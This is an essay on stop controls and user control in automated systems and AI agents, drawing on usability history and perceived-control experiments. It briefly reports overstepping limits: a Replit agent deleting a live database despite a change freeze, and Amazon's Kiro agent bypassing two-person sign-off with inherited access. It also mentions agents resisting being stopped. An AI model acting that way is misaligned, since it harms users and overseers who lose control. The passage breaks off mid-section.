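# Stop controls and user control in automated systems

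## What a stop control is and the ways it can be missing

A stop control is any means by which a person can halt an automated system while it is running, such as the red button beside an escalator or the Cancel button on a file transfer. On October 20, 2025, some owners of Eight Sleep's heated, tilting beds were left without one. The beds depend on a program that runs on servers rented from Amazon, which went down that morning. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1243* describes the beds as stuck at their last settings. One user, quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *Smart bed company reveals new outage mode after AWS crash* (2025), wrote that their girlfriend's side of the bed had set itself to 110 degrees Fahrenheit (43 °C) and would not turn down. Another user could not log in to the app. 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People's $2,700 Smartbeds* mentions a woman who had to unplug her bed.

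The plug also worked as a stop control, though it shut off everything else the bed does. The company's chief executive apologised, and the company announced a mode for outages.

Interface designers have argued since the 1980s that people need a way out of whatever a computer is doing, and safety engineers have standards for emergency stops on machinery. The usability argument is that a system takes some control away from users if they cannot stop it. How far this holds depends on which kind of stop is missing and why.

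### Stopping, pausing, cancelling and undoing

Suppose a program is emailing 500 invoices. It has sent 200 and started on the next when a clerk notices that the invoices all list an old bank account number. What the clerk can do depends on which controls the program has.

An emergency stop is meant to avert harm quickly. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) quotes ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, under which a single human action triggers the stop and the stop overrides all other functions. In the invoice program, it would interrupt the 201st invoice immediately, even halfway through a record. A pause halts the work but keeps its state, so the clerk can correct the account number and let the program continue from the same place. Cancelling ends the job permanently, and the remaining invoices stay unsent unless someone starts a new job.

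None of these affects the 200 invoices already in customers' inboxes. Those need an undo, which reverses the effects of past actions but doesn't prevent further ones. With email, the clerk can probably do no more than send 200 corrections. If the invoices were on the company's own web portal, withdrawing them might take one click. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and AI systems, states more generally that an operation can be undone only if it is designed to preserve whatever is needed to reverse it.

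An off setting is a lasting choice that keeps a feature from running at all. For example, Pinterest users can turn off recommendations from its AI system, according to a catalogue of design patterns by Projects by IF. The clerk could switch off automatic invoicing to prevent next month's batch, but in many programs this month's invoices would continue to go out.

| Control | The 201st invoice, half sent | The remaining 299 | The first 200 |
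|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Breaks off at once | Stay unsent | No change |
| Pause | Finishes or waits | Wait, ready to resume | No change |
| Cancel | Finishes or drops out | Drop out of the job | No change |
| Undo | No change | No change | Withdrawal or correction, where possible |
| Off setting | Usually no change | Usually no change, but no batch next month | No change |

Strictly speaking, only the emergency stop, the pause and the cancel are stop controls, but button labels are a poor guide to which is which. Gmail's "undo send" cancels an email before it leaves. Packt's *Allow users to undo destructive actions* explains that Gmail holds the message back for 20 seconds. In 1986, Smith and Mosier's *Guidelines for Designing User Interface Software* used CANCEL for something close to undo, which erased the changes a user had just made and restored the previous display. It listed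 END, PAUSE, SUSPEND and several other options alongside CANCEL, and recommended a distinct name for each. Its example of bad practice was a single INTERRUPT key that did one thing when pressed once and another when pressed twice, which would leave users unsure what they had just done. A clerk who presses Cancel believing that it recalls the first 200 invoices has much the same problem.

### The rule about clearly marked exits

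The best-known version of the design rule came four years later, in Molich and Nielsen's *Improving a human-computer dialogue* (1990). The paper reported on a contest in the Danish edition of *Computerworld*, in which 77 designers and programmers looked for faults in the screens of an invented telephone directory. Molich and Nielsen sorted the faults using a checklist of nine principles. One of these, "Provide Clearly Marked Exits", began: "A system should never capture users in situations that have no visible escape." They explained that people often pick a function by mistake and then need an "emergency exit" that lets them leave without going through a long dialogue.

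One of the 30 faults in the exercise was that the opening prompt might have no such exit. The average entrant found 11 of the 30. The nine principles came from Molich and Nielsen's experience, and nobody had tested the directory on real users. The article is therefore better evidence of what experienced designers believed than of how a missing exit affects people.

Nielsen later included the rule in a list of ten heuristics, or rules of thumb, under the name "user control and freedom", and kept the emergency exit. *Ten Usability Heuristics* distinguishes the ten from specific usability guidelines. A designer who follows this one knows to provide a way out but still has to decide where the button goes and how fast it must work. Cohoon (2026), a user-experience researcher at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, traces the need for a stop button on AI systems to the 1990 rule.

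That extension needs further justification, because the usual reason for the rule is that people press the wrong thing. Nielsen Norman Group's poster *Jakob's Ten Usability Heuristics* still starts from the fact that users perform actions by mistake. GroupLab's *Clearly Marked Exits*, a University of Calgary teaching page, adds that users will find ways to make errors however much the interface improves. An automated system can also go wrong without any user error, so the clerk with the invoices may have done everything right.

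A second difference is that a screen like the one in the 1990 contest mostly waited for the next keystroke, so a user who got back to the menu was out of trouble. A program that is sending invoices does not wait, and it may keep running after the clerk closes its window. The opening sentence of the 1990 rule fits such programs better than the reason behind it does, because people can be left without an escape no matter who made the mistake.

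### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, an AI that writes text, chooses and carries out a series of actions using software tools. Willison, a software blogger, describes it more briefly as a model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

The model only produces text. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, describes the ordinary program around it, which programmers call a harness or, more plainly, agent software. This program sends the model a request, reads the reply, carries out the action requested, sends back the result, and repeats until the work is done. In the invoice job, the model's first reply might be a request to open the customer list. The agent software opens the list and returns its contents, and the model then replies with a request to email the first customer. According to Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent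 Loop*, an agent differs from a chatbot because the agent's output comes back to it as new input, whereas a chatbot is finished once it returns text.

A run is one continuous stretch of an agent's work on a request. Some runs last hours or days. *Slow AI* (Nielsen, 2025) compares these to the batch jobs of the punch-card era, when people handed in a stack of cards and came back the next morning for the printout.

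A person can try to stop an agent through its model or through the agent software that executes the model's requests. As Perez points out, a model that writes a request to send an email has not sent it. The email goes out only when the agent software, which has access to the account, executes the request. Telling the model to stop works only if the model reads the message and complies. If the person halts the agent software instead, nothing the model writes next will be executed.

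*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines a broader property, interruptibility, which means that human operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so. The term is probably more useful without the reversal, because a company can build an agent that halts on command but cannot undo some of its actions, such as sending an email that a customer has already read.

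### Five ways to be without an off option

Sometimes no stop control exists. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, reviewed the public documentation of 30 prominent agents and found a pause or stop mechanism in 20. Four could act autonomously and had no documented way to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. The researchers did not test the products, so some of the four may have an undocumented stop control. The survey covers products only up to the end of 2025.

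In Perez's study, two language models coded about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and Perez kept 1,213 for analysis. In about 80 percent of those, nobody stopped the system. This figure is not a count of missing stop buttons, because the incidents include deepfakes and fraud, where it is not obvious what a button would halt. Perez found that those cases mostly lacked the legal authority to stop the system, while cases involving physical harm or agents mostly lacked the technical means.

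A stop control can also exist without people knowing about it or thinking to use it. Washington's transit authority at first didn't publicise its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranks. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Even a marked button can go unused. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button beside them, and he died ten days later. The local transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders of the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, someone used the stop button within about two minutes. Perez recounts all of these cases. Two accidents are too few to show that the campaign made the difference.

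Other stop controls exist, but the person who needs them cannot use them. Perez imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person in the kitchen is a child with no account on the system. The oven has no stop button that anyone present can press, as an escalator does. Similarly, the Eight Sleep customer had an account but could not log in.

Pressing a control may have no effect, as with the bed that would not turn down. This happens easily in software because the button and the work are often in different places. The clerk's Stop button may be in a browser while a server sends the invoices. Even careful builders can get this partly wrong. Joshi graded a self-built agent program against a 30-item checklist and marked the item on stopping as not met, although the item's core rule, that no new tool action or model request may start after a stop, had passed a test.

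A stop can also work but disrupt or discard so much that people avoid using it. Staufer and colleagues found that on some business platforms, the only choice is to stop all agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. A manager with one misbehaving agent and forty useful ones will hesitate to do either. Nielsen expects that a user who sees poor results 20 hours into a run will likewise be inclined to let it continue if the only option is to cancel and delete everything. Nielsen's remedy is to show the user what can be saved, since if 80 percent of the work is reusable, trying again takes four hours instead of twenty. Nielsen is reasoning as a designer from the sunk-cost fallacy, the habit of continuing with something because of the time or money already spent on it, and gives no measurements of how often people let bad runs continue.

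These situations may feel the same to the user, but they need different fixes. A better label helps when users don't know a stop button exists, but not when the stop command never reaches the system.

### The five links of a stop

A successful stop has five steps: someone notices trouble, reaches the control and delivers the command, the system carries it out, and someone deals with the unfinished work. If any step fails, the stop fails or is incomplete. The invoice job shows how this can happen if an AI agent is now doing it on a server somewhere.

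The clerk first has to notice that something is wrong. Even with a perfect stop button on the desk, the clerk will not press it while everything looks fine, and the first sign of the old account number may be a phone call from a customer.

Next the clerk has to reach the control, which means knowing where it is, having permission to use it and getting to it in time. Then the command has to reach the agent software on the server. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* found that the people in its incidents who regained control generally did so from outside the interface they had been using to direct the system. They used a second device or went through an administrator, and in one case the police entered an apartment.

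Once the command arrives, the system has to obey it. The invoice agent, for example, must start no further actions and stop in a safe state, meaning one in which it does no further harm. With older machines, engineers worry that momentum or worn parts will interfere with stopping. An AI agent may also have a reason to avoid being stopped.

The remaining problem is unfinished work. The agent may have sent the 201st invoice without recording it, in which case a resumed run will send it again. Perez notes that a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and that a clean stop has to close each of them. If next week's payment reminders are already in the mail system's queue, they will go out with the old account number days after the agent has stopped.

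## Why a missing stop control takes control from the user

The clerk with the 500 invoices chose to start the program, which was sensible at the time. According to the usability argument, the clerk stays in control of what the program does afterwards only if the clerk can also stop it.

### The argument in premises

1. People start automated systems without foreseeing everything the systems will do.
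2. Some errors show only once a system is running.
3. If the user cannot stop the system, the decision to start it is the last one the user makes about that run.
4. The user has to live with at least some of the results.
5. So a user without a stop control bears the results of actions over which they have no power.

"Control" here means being able to change what a process does in response to how it is going. Someone who lights a firework causes the explosion but has no control over the rocket once it leaves the ground. Much of the disagreement about the argument is about this definition. A reader who thinks that control requires only a free choice at the start can accept the four premises and still deny that the user has lost control.

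The first two premises are modest. The user of an AI agent cannot read its steps beforehand, because the model picks each step after seeing the result of the last one. The second premise requires only that some errors cannot be found by checking a sample. The clerk could have caught the old account number by checking a sample invoice, but no sample would reveal that the mail service starts sending everything twice after the 150th message.

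The third premise needs qualifying. An agent that waits for approval before each email effectively gives the clerk a stop control, since the clerk can withhold approval. For some other programs, the missing stop hardly matters. A spelling corrector finishes before anyone could press a button, and if one keystroke reverses everything it did, the user has lost nothing. The premise matters for systems that run long enough for a person to react and that do things nobody can fully reverse.

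Users of those systems need a working stop control to stay in control, at least where errors matter, but having one is not enough. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* contrasts two incidents. In February 2023, a journalist spent two hours trying to get plain search results out of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which kept producing declarations of love. The journalist could have closed the window at any point. In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a business founder's live database even though the founder had ordered a freeze on changes, and the founder found out only afterward. A stop button would have helped only if the founder had been watching and had pressed it before the deletion.

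User control requires more than a stop control and a user who notices the problem. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), an overview of the field, lists awareness of the situation, an understandable interface and the authority to make the final decision. *Toward a Unified Framework for Collaborative Design of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) warns that users cannot make informed decisions about correcting an AI system without adequate explanations. A stop control also offers the clerk only a choice between wrong invoices and no invoices, when the clerk wanted correct ones.

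### The Shneiderman–Maes debate

In 1997 Shneiderman and Maes publicly debated whether people should hand tasks to software at all, first at a workshop in January and then at the CHI conference in Atlanta in March. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from those debates.

Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, argued for direct manipulation, a term Shneiderman had coined in 1982 for interfaces in which people act on visible objects by pointing at them, see the result immediately and can reverse it. One example was FilmFinder, which plotted about 1,500 films on a chart and redrew it within a tenth of a second as the user moved sliders for length or picked a category. A program like this barely needs a stop control, because it acts only when the user does.

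Shneiderman argued that users who understand the display and can predict the system will feel in control, and that people who feel in control are willing to take responsibility for what they do. In Shneiderman's view, talk of intelligent, autonomous agents undermines this because it presents the computer as responsible for failures that a programmer or an operator caused. The press release for CHI 97 (1997) summarized this side's view that most users want control and a sense of accomplishment.

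Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, argued for software agents, which are programs that store a user's preferences, act without waiting for a command, and keep running while the user does something else. Maes thought people would have to delegate because computers now connected them to a vast, constantly changing network, most users were no longer professionals, and the number of things to keep track of kept growing. One of the laboratory's agents, Kasbah, sold second-hand goods. A student could tell it to offer a U2 album for $12, accept no less than $9, and lower the price only towards the end of two months.

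Maes then responded to the complaint that using agents means giving up all control. Even if a car had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, Maes would still leave the job to a mechanic, without knowing exactly how the mechanic would do it. Maes was willing to give up control over the details as long as the work turned out more or less satisfactory and saved time. But while users should be able to hand tasks over, Maes said, they "must never feel out of control".

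Shneiderman was delighted with Maes's last slide, on understanding and control, and said it could have been one of his own. Both wanted the part of the system that people deal with to be predictable. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" on software that adapts itself, provided it does so out of sight, like a car engine that adjusts to the temperature while the driver just turns the key. Maes called agents a complement to well-designed interfaces and said that users must be able to bypass the agents. She also agreed that people should take responsibility for agents working on their behalf.

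That last concession strengthens the fourth premise. If people remain responsible for work they have delegated, they have more reason to want a way to stop it. Neither debater said much about stop buttons in the debate, but Shneiderman discussed related controls in *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*. He complained that agent designs rarely let anyone monitor the agent's performance. For automated sequences that users program themselves, he called for a way to halt and resume a run and to undo unexpected damage.

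Maes's condition is weaker than it looks because it is about how users feel. A Stop button that did nothing would satisfy it until somebody pressed the button. Maes probably did not intend this, since she also said users should have control when they want it.

Maes's defence of delegation also had a limited scope. Someone in the audience pointed out that users are very good at making mistakes and asked about cockpits and medical systems. Maes replied that the laboratory worked on cases where errors do little harm, such as an agent suggesting a web page the user doesn't care about, because agents that are always right would be very hard to build. Agents now have access to live databases, so their errors can do serious harm. As delegation spreads into such work, the condition Maes attached to it becomes more important.

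### Horvitz and the cost of a wrong guess

Two years later, Horvitz tried to combine the two approaches in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. In a mixed-initiative system, either the person or the program can take the next step. The sixth of Horvitz's twelve principles is to provide efficient ways to start an automated service directly and to stop it.

The 1990 rule on clearly marked exits was meant for users who pick the wrong function. Horvitz wanted users to be able to stop a program because one that is unsure of what they want will sometimes act when it shouldn't. His argument gives a reason for stop controls in automated systems, which the older rule did not.

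The example was LookOut, a program that worked alongside Microsoft's Outlook. It read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment without asking. In one mode, an animated character asked the question, and the user could dismiss it by closing the message or saying "not now" or "go away".

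Horvitz used decision theory to work out when such a program should act. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the service. Let *b* be the benefit of acting when the user does want it, compared with doing nothing, and let *c* be the cost of acting when the user does not. Acting has the higher expected value when

*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*,

which means when *p* is greater than *c* / (*b* + *c*). Horvitz calls this threshold *p*\*.

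A stop control can lower *c*, the harm from an unwanted action. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *b* is 0.6 and that *c* is 0.9 when the user can't stop the action. The program should then act only if it is more than 60 percent sure that the user wants the action. If the user can dismiss the action at once, reducing *c* to 0.2, the threshold falls to 25 percent. A good stop control can therefore justify more automation, but only when stopping the action can still prevent harm. An unwanted email that leaves the moment the agent acts does the same harm with or without a stop button, so for actions like that it makes more sense for the program to ask first.

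### Controllability in standards and guidelines

Official standards contain the same idea in more general terms. ISO 9241-110 (2020), part of ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction*, has a principle called controllability, whose first group of recommendations concerns interruption by the user. Userfocus' *ISO 9241 Part 110*, a summary of an earlier edition, explains controllability as the user's ability to control the pace and sequence of the interaction. If users cannot interrupt a program, they lose control of both. In 1986, Smith and Mosier had already grouped starting, interrupting and terminating a transaction under the heading of sequence control.

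ISO confirmed the standard in 2025, so it is current, but it does not cover the specifics of AI features or safety-critical systems. Under the standard, the weight of each principle depends on the users, the task and the consequences. This is consistent with the argument above, which is weak where errors are trivial.

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, a Microsoft paper by Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019), proposes 18 guidelines for AI features, three of which bear on stopping. Guideline 8 is to make unwanted AI services easy to dismiss or ignore, and Guideline 9 is to make the system easy to correct when it is wrong. Guideline 17 is to provide global controls, which are settings for what the system monitors and how it behaves in general, including off settings.

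The team started with 168 recommendations from products, articles and research papers and condensed them to 20. Eleven team members then tested these on 13 products and features and cut the list to 18. In the main study, which covered 20 products, 49 interface design practitioners each examined one AI feature of a popular product, such as the route planner in a navigation app, and looked for places where it followed or broke each guideline. After cleaning, the data contained 785 responses: 313 cases of a guideline applied, 277 of a guideline violated, 89 neutral ones and 106 where the practitioner judged that the guideline did not apply. Eleven experts then compared the old and new wording of nine revised guidelines and preferred the new wording for all but one.

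Some of the violations involve missing or inadequate stop controls. One practitioner could get rid of a phone's word suggestions only by dismissing the whole keyboard. Another could not work out how to turn off an activity tracker's background step counting. An email program let users turn its sorting feature on or off only as a whole. Violations of the global controls guideline far outnumbered applications, so Amershi and colleagues list it among the important guidelines that few products follow.

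The study shows that practitioners can recognise the guidelines and find examples in real products, but it did not measure whether people are better off with products that follow them. Most of the products it covered recommended, sorted or predicted things, and a person can ignore a bad film suggestion. None of the 18 guidelines deals directly with stopping a long job that is already changing things in the world.

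More recent guidance for agents addresses the user's ability to stop them. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) proposes testing for shared control by checking whether users can inspect, interrupt, override or redirect an agent's actions. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) distinguishes interruption, in which the user pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, in which the user also steps in and does the work. One of its examples of takeover is OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. The paper adds that designers must decide whether an interrupted agent should stop immediately or finish its current step. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) says factory managers should be able to end an AI system's control of the machinery with a single click.

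Users also seem to prioritize control. *A Framework of User Experience Principles for Human-AI Agent Interaction* (2026) asked people to rank eight principles for workplace agents. In the paper version of the survey, 65 percent placed human control among their top three and 40 percent placed it first. These rankings reflect what people say they value, and someone who ranks control first may still never use a stop button.

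### Objections

A stop control lets people accept a program's likely benefits and withdraw if an unlikely problem turns up. Without one, the clerk has to decide whether to accept all of the program's risks before starting it, when the clerk knows least. One reply is that nobody forced the clerk to start the program, and that the clerk could have sent the invoices by hand if the risks were unacceptable. But the clerk would then have had to give up automatic invoicing altogether to guard against one wrong account number.

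The objection is stronger when people deliberately give up the power to stop. Someone may install a website blocker that they cannot switch off before five o'clock because they expect to want to. This is reasonable, but they still give up control for the afternoon. The argument leaves open whether that loss is sometimes worth it. Few people who start an invoicing program, however, intend to give up the power to stop it.

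Delegating a task means giving up control of its details, but not of whether it continues. Maes's example of the mechanic is about the details, and a customer who supervised the repair all day would not have delegated it. The customer can still phone the garage and call off the repair, perhaps on hearing what it will cost, even if that may leave a bill for the work done so far and an engine in pieces. Keeping that option makes delegating no less convenient.

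Limits set in advance give the user some of the control that a stop control would. The Kasbah seller set a lowest price and a deadline, which prevents a sale at $5 even if the seller never checks on the agent again. But people set limits for the problems they foresee. If the seller finds a deep scratch on the disc in the second week, the lowest price doesn't help, and the seller needs to withdraw the agent before it finds a buyer.

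People also commonly delegate tasks without being able to stop them personally. Airline passengers cannot halt a flight, and few would want other passengers to be able to. They accept this partly because trained people on board can divert or land the plane. This suggests that the person who delegates does not always need to hold the stop control, as long as someone competent holds it and acts for them. When a clerk's invoicing agent runs unattended on a server, no one is there to stop it on the clerk's behalf.

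A more practical worry is that controls burden people. Shneiderman, who championed user control, admitted that consulting users before each change can disrupt their thinking and annoy them. Horvitz wanted programs to consider the downside of bothering someone needlessly, and Maes said that designers could not go on adding sliders and buttons. These complaints apply fully to approval requests. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes practitioners who often have to choose between letting an agent run to the end and approving every step. It also cites earlier research in which people assigned to check automated recommendations came to accept them without real scrutiny.

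Users need to do little to accommodate a stop control, because it can stay on the screen for months without requiring a response. They do have to watch the system closely enough to know when to press it, and a designer who assumes the button adds no work overlooks that effort. People in a hurry can also tell only a limited number of stop controls apart. These problems are a good reason to provide one obvious stop control instead of nine, but they don't justify leaving it out.

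The last difficulty is that users can be wrong. Asked about cockpits, Shneiderman answered that operators who are uncertain what an automatic system will do tend to disengage it, even when it could have helped them. Shneiderman proposed making systems simple and predictable and training users for emergencies, because in an emergency people can do only what they have rehearsed.

Removing the stop control would leave nobody able to interrupt the system's own errors. A better response to mistaken stops is to limit the harm they do. If the clerk pauses the invoices over a false alarm, customers get them ten minutes late, whereas failing to pause over a real one sends out 299 more wrong account numbers. For machines and vehicles that are dangerous to halt, a mistaken stop can do more harm than a missed one, so the user's stop may have to bring the system to a safe state more slowly.

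A stop can also hurt people other than the user. If an agent is restoring a broken online service and its user halts it halfway, customers still can't use the service. The argument supports the user's claim to some control, but not a claim that overrides the interests of everyone else the system affects.

Other people affected by an agent also have a claim to a way of stopping it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* reports that in 2025 Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. The agent had inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed the two-person sign-off required for such changes. The customers who lost the service had never used the agent and had no part in the decision to start it, so the reasoning behind the fourth premise applies to them at least as strongly as to the engineer. Giving each customer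 a button that halts an engineer's agent would be unworkable, but someone has to be able to stop the agent on their behalf.

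## What experiments show about having a way to stop

Maes wanted users never to feel out of control. Psychologists had been inducing that feeling in laboratories since the late 1960s, usually with loud noise. They had found that giving people a button to stop the noise could reduce some of the feeling's effects, even though people hardly ever pressed it.

### The noise experiments

Glass, Singer and Friedman described early experiments of this kind in *Psychic Cost of Adaptation to an Environmental Stressor* (1969), and Glass and Singer gave a fuller account in *Urban Stress* (1972). The researchers played identical bursts of noise to two groups of people working on simple tasks. One group could press a button to end the noise if it became too bothersome, but few did.

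Both groups soon got used to the noise and worked about as well as before. After the noise ended, people gave up sooner on insoluble puzzles and made more mistakes in proofreading. These after-effects were weaker in people who had been given the button. They were also weaker when the noise came at predictable times, so the button may have helped partly by reducing uncertainty.

Klein, Faraday and colleagues later replicated the procedure in *Gender Differences in Biobehavioral Aftereffects of Stress* (2004). They put 62 healthy adults, one at a time, in a small soundproofed room for 25 minutes. Two-thirds of them heard a burst of noise once a minute at an unpredictable moment. The bursts averaged nine seconds and mixed voices in different languages with ringing phones and typewriters, at 103 to 108 decibels. Meanwhile they did arithmetic and compared pairs of numbers and cubes.

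The experimenter told one of the noise groups that a button beside the chair would end the noise at any point. She said she would prefer that they not use it, but the choice was theirs. The other noise group had the same button, but nobody mentioned it. The button worked, and none of the 20 people who knew what it was for pressed it. The experiment therefore compares people who knew about a stop control with people who didn't. It varied perceived control, a person's belief that they could end or change what is happening, whether or not they do.

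Afterwards everyone tried to trace a diagram without lifting the pen or going over a line twice, which was impossible. They had 20 copies and could move on to a second diagram whenever they liked. Women who had heard the noise without knowing about the button gave up sooner than women who had known about it, who persisted about as long as women who had sat in silence. The button made no difference among men, and both groups of men who had heard the noise persisted longer than those who had not. Klein and colleagues wonder whether the noise made the men competitive. Each group had only 9 to 11 people, so a larger study might find no difference between the sexes, or a different one.

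After the noise, both men and women with the button had lower blood pressure than those without it, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. People with the button also had lower blood pressure than people who had heard no noise, which is hard to explain if the button helped only by making the noise easier to bear. Klein and colleagues suggest that the group that heard no noise was bored, or was waiting for a noise that never came.

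Glass and Singer treated giving up early on an insoluble puzzle as a sign of frustration. That interpretation is also debatable, because a person who stops after four attempts has arguably judged the puzzle better than one who makes fifteen.

Nobody pressed the button, so any benefit must have come from what people believed rather than from a reduction in noise. They may have felt safer knowing that they could get out. Or they may have minded the noise less because they had chosen to put up with it when they could have ended it. The second explanation is hard to rule out because the experimenter had asked them not to press the button.

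Sherrod, Hage and colleagues (1977), in *Effects of personal causation and perceived control*, tested control over starting the noise and control over ending it, separately and together. The paper's subtitle, "The more control, the better", fits the usability argument that choosing to start something does not make up for being unable to end it.

Outside the laboratory, *Human response to environmental noise*, a survey of 1,015 people, found that perceived control over aircraft noise predicted some of the noise's effects better than its loudness did, though not all of them. People may feel helpless because the noise bothers them, so the survey cannot show whether the helplessness or the annoyance came first. Most of the laboratory after-effects were measured only over a short period. Glass, Singer and Pennebaker (1977), in *Behavioral and Physiological Effects of Uncontrollable Environmental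 Events*, describe them as mainly deficits in performance soon after the noise. Researchers have found similar deficits after electric shocks and bureaucratic frustrations, but also after tasks that were merely demanding, so the deficits can occur even when people have a way to stop.

### Gardner and informed consent

In 1978 Gardner reported experiments in which the after-effects did not appear when participants had given informed consent. To obtain informed consent, researchers explain beforehand what will happen and normally tell participants that they may leave at any time. Gardner's explanation was that this procedure gave people a form of control. Someone who has been told they can leave already has a way to end the noise, even without a button.

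This is a problem for the original finding because informed consent is now standard, and an effect that disappears under standard procedure is difficult to check. The effect may also matter less in ordinary life, where people can often leave a noisy room. But if Gardner was right about the cause, the result supports Glass and Singer's interpretation, since telling participants on a consent form that they could leave would have removed the same after-effects that Glass and Singer had weakened with a button.

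An explanation like this can also protect a weak finding, because it lets a failure to reproduce the after-effects count as evidence for them. A missing after-effect alone could equally mean that there was little or no effect to begin with. The important comparison is therefore between people who are told they may leave and people who aren't, with everything else the same.

The 2004 replication complicates Gardner's account. All of its participants gave informed consent, but the women without the button still gave up early. When asked afterwards, everyone in that group believed that they could not have signalled the experimenter to turn off the noise, so agreeing to take part had apparently not made them feel that they could stop it. A participant can be free to leave an experiment without being able to silence the noise and carry on. Similarly, a clerk may be free to cancel the company's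 software subscription but have no way to stop this morning's invoices.

### The panic button

A stop control can also make people more uneasy, depending on how it is presented. In *The Contribution of Nondeprivation Factors in the Production of Sensory Deprivation Effects*, Orne and Scheibe (1964) suspected that the strange experiences reported in sensory deprivation research came partly from cues in the experiments, not just the deprivation itself. They left 20 male students alone, one at a time, for four hours in an ordinary, well-lit room with a sandwich and a stack of numbers to add up.

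Ten of the students met an experimenter in a white coat who asked whether they had ever had fainting spells. They saw a tray labelled "Emergency Tray", signed a form releasing the hospital from liability, and learned that they could get out by pressing a red button marked "Emergency Alarm". The other ten met an experimenter in business clothes and could get out by knocking on the window.

The first group became restless after about an hour, and some reported that the walls were wavering or objects on the desk were moving. They did worse than the other group on 13 of 14 test measures, but only six of the differences were statistically significant, even by a lenient standard. One member of the first group pressed the alarm. In the other group, one student knocked on the window three minutes before the four hours were up.

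Both groups had a way out that worked, and the button was only one of several alarming details, so the experiment does not show how much the button contributed. Orne and Scheibe argue that a panic button raises people's expectation that something intolerable may happen. A clerk who sees a large red emergency stop on an invoicing program might likewise conclude that the program is dangerous. That is useful to know if it's true, but otherwise a plain Stop button would work with less alarm.

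### A forecast that people can adjust

Having some control may also affect whether people use an automated system. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to estimate the percentile ranks of 20 real high-school students on a mathematics test. Participants earned up to $5 for accuracy. They could use a statistical model's estimates, which they knew were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

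When participants had to choose between using the model's estimates unchanged and not using the model at all, only 32 percent chose the model. The share was 76 percent among those who could adjust each estimate by up to 10 percentiles, and 73 percent among those who could overrule 10 of the 20 estimates. The groups with these options also made smaller errors and earned more, because more of them relied on the model.

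A second study, with 816 people online, varied how far participants could adjust the model's estimates. When they could not adjust them at all, 47 percent chose the model. When they could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71, 71 and 68 percent chose it, with no detectable difference between the three limits. Two percentiles is small compared with a typical error of 17.5, and those who chose the model under that limit moved its estimates by only 1.3 on average. People seem to have wanted some say in the result, but not to have minded much how little they had. In a third study, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who could modify the estimates were more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe that the model was better than they were.

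Adjusting an estimate differs from stopping the model, because the model keeps working and the participant changes what it produces. Overruling an estimate is closer to a stop because it discards the model's answer, but the participant then had to supply another. The stakes were also low, since a bad estimate cost the participant part of a small bonus and did not affect the student.

The participants who could change nothing were in much the same position as a clerk who must accept all of a program's risks before starting it. In the first study, two-thirds of them turned down a model that would probably have earned them more. These studies did not test whether a stop control reassures people as being able to make adjustments does. If it does, adding one could persuade more people to use a system, whether it is good or bad.

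### Working alongside software

More recent experiments measure the sense of agency, the feeling that one is the cause of what happens. In one by Le et al. (2026), reported in *Working with an online artificial partner enhances implicit and reduces explicit sense of agency*, a shape grew on a screen and people had to press a key to stop it in time. The experiment had 123 participants, according to PsyPost's *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows*. People felt less in control when they believed that an artificial partner might also act.

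An indirect measure showed the opposite. People tend to judge the time between their action and its result as shorter than it is, and psychologists often treat this illusion, called temporal binding, as an unconscious sign of agency. Binding was stronger with the artificial partner. The two measures evidently capture different things, so a study that used only one could report that agency had risen or fallen, depending on which it used.

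For stop controls, the ratings are probably the more worrying result. Le explains them by diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less responsible for acting when someone else might act. People still had the key, but they felt that stopping the shape was less up to them. A clerk who knows that a second program is checking the invoices may also feel that pressing the Stop button is less up to them.

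Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026), in *Am I in Control?*, changed TikTok's feed so that each video played only when the user started it. This raised people's sense of agency and made them less likely to lose track of time. Splitting the feed into pages had subtler effects, but people liked that version best, so the change that gives users the most control may not be the one they would choose.

The videos and growing shapes in these experiments are very different from an agent that works for hours. In *Agency Over Time*, Sarraf and Iden (2026) plan a four-week experiment with an AI writing assistant. They will vary whether the user or the system starts each exchange and how far the user can steer it. This will be closer to office work, but the assistant only makes suggestions, which a user can ignore. None of these experiments gives people a running agent and varies whether they can interrupt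 it.

### Buttons that do nothing

A person has actual control over an outcome if what they do changes how likely it is. Alloy and Abramson (1979) gave people a button and varied how much control it gave them over whether a light came on, from none to 75 percent. People who had more control believed they had more.

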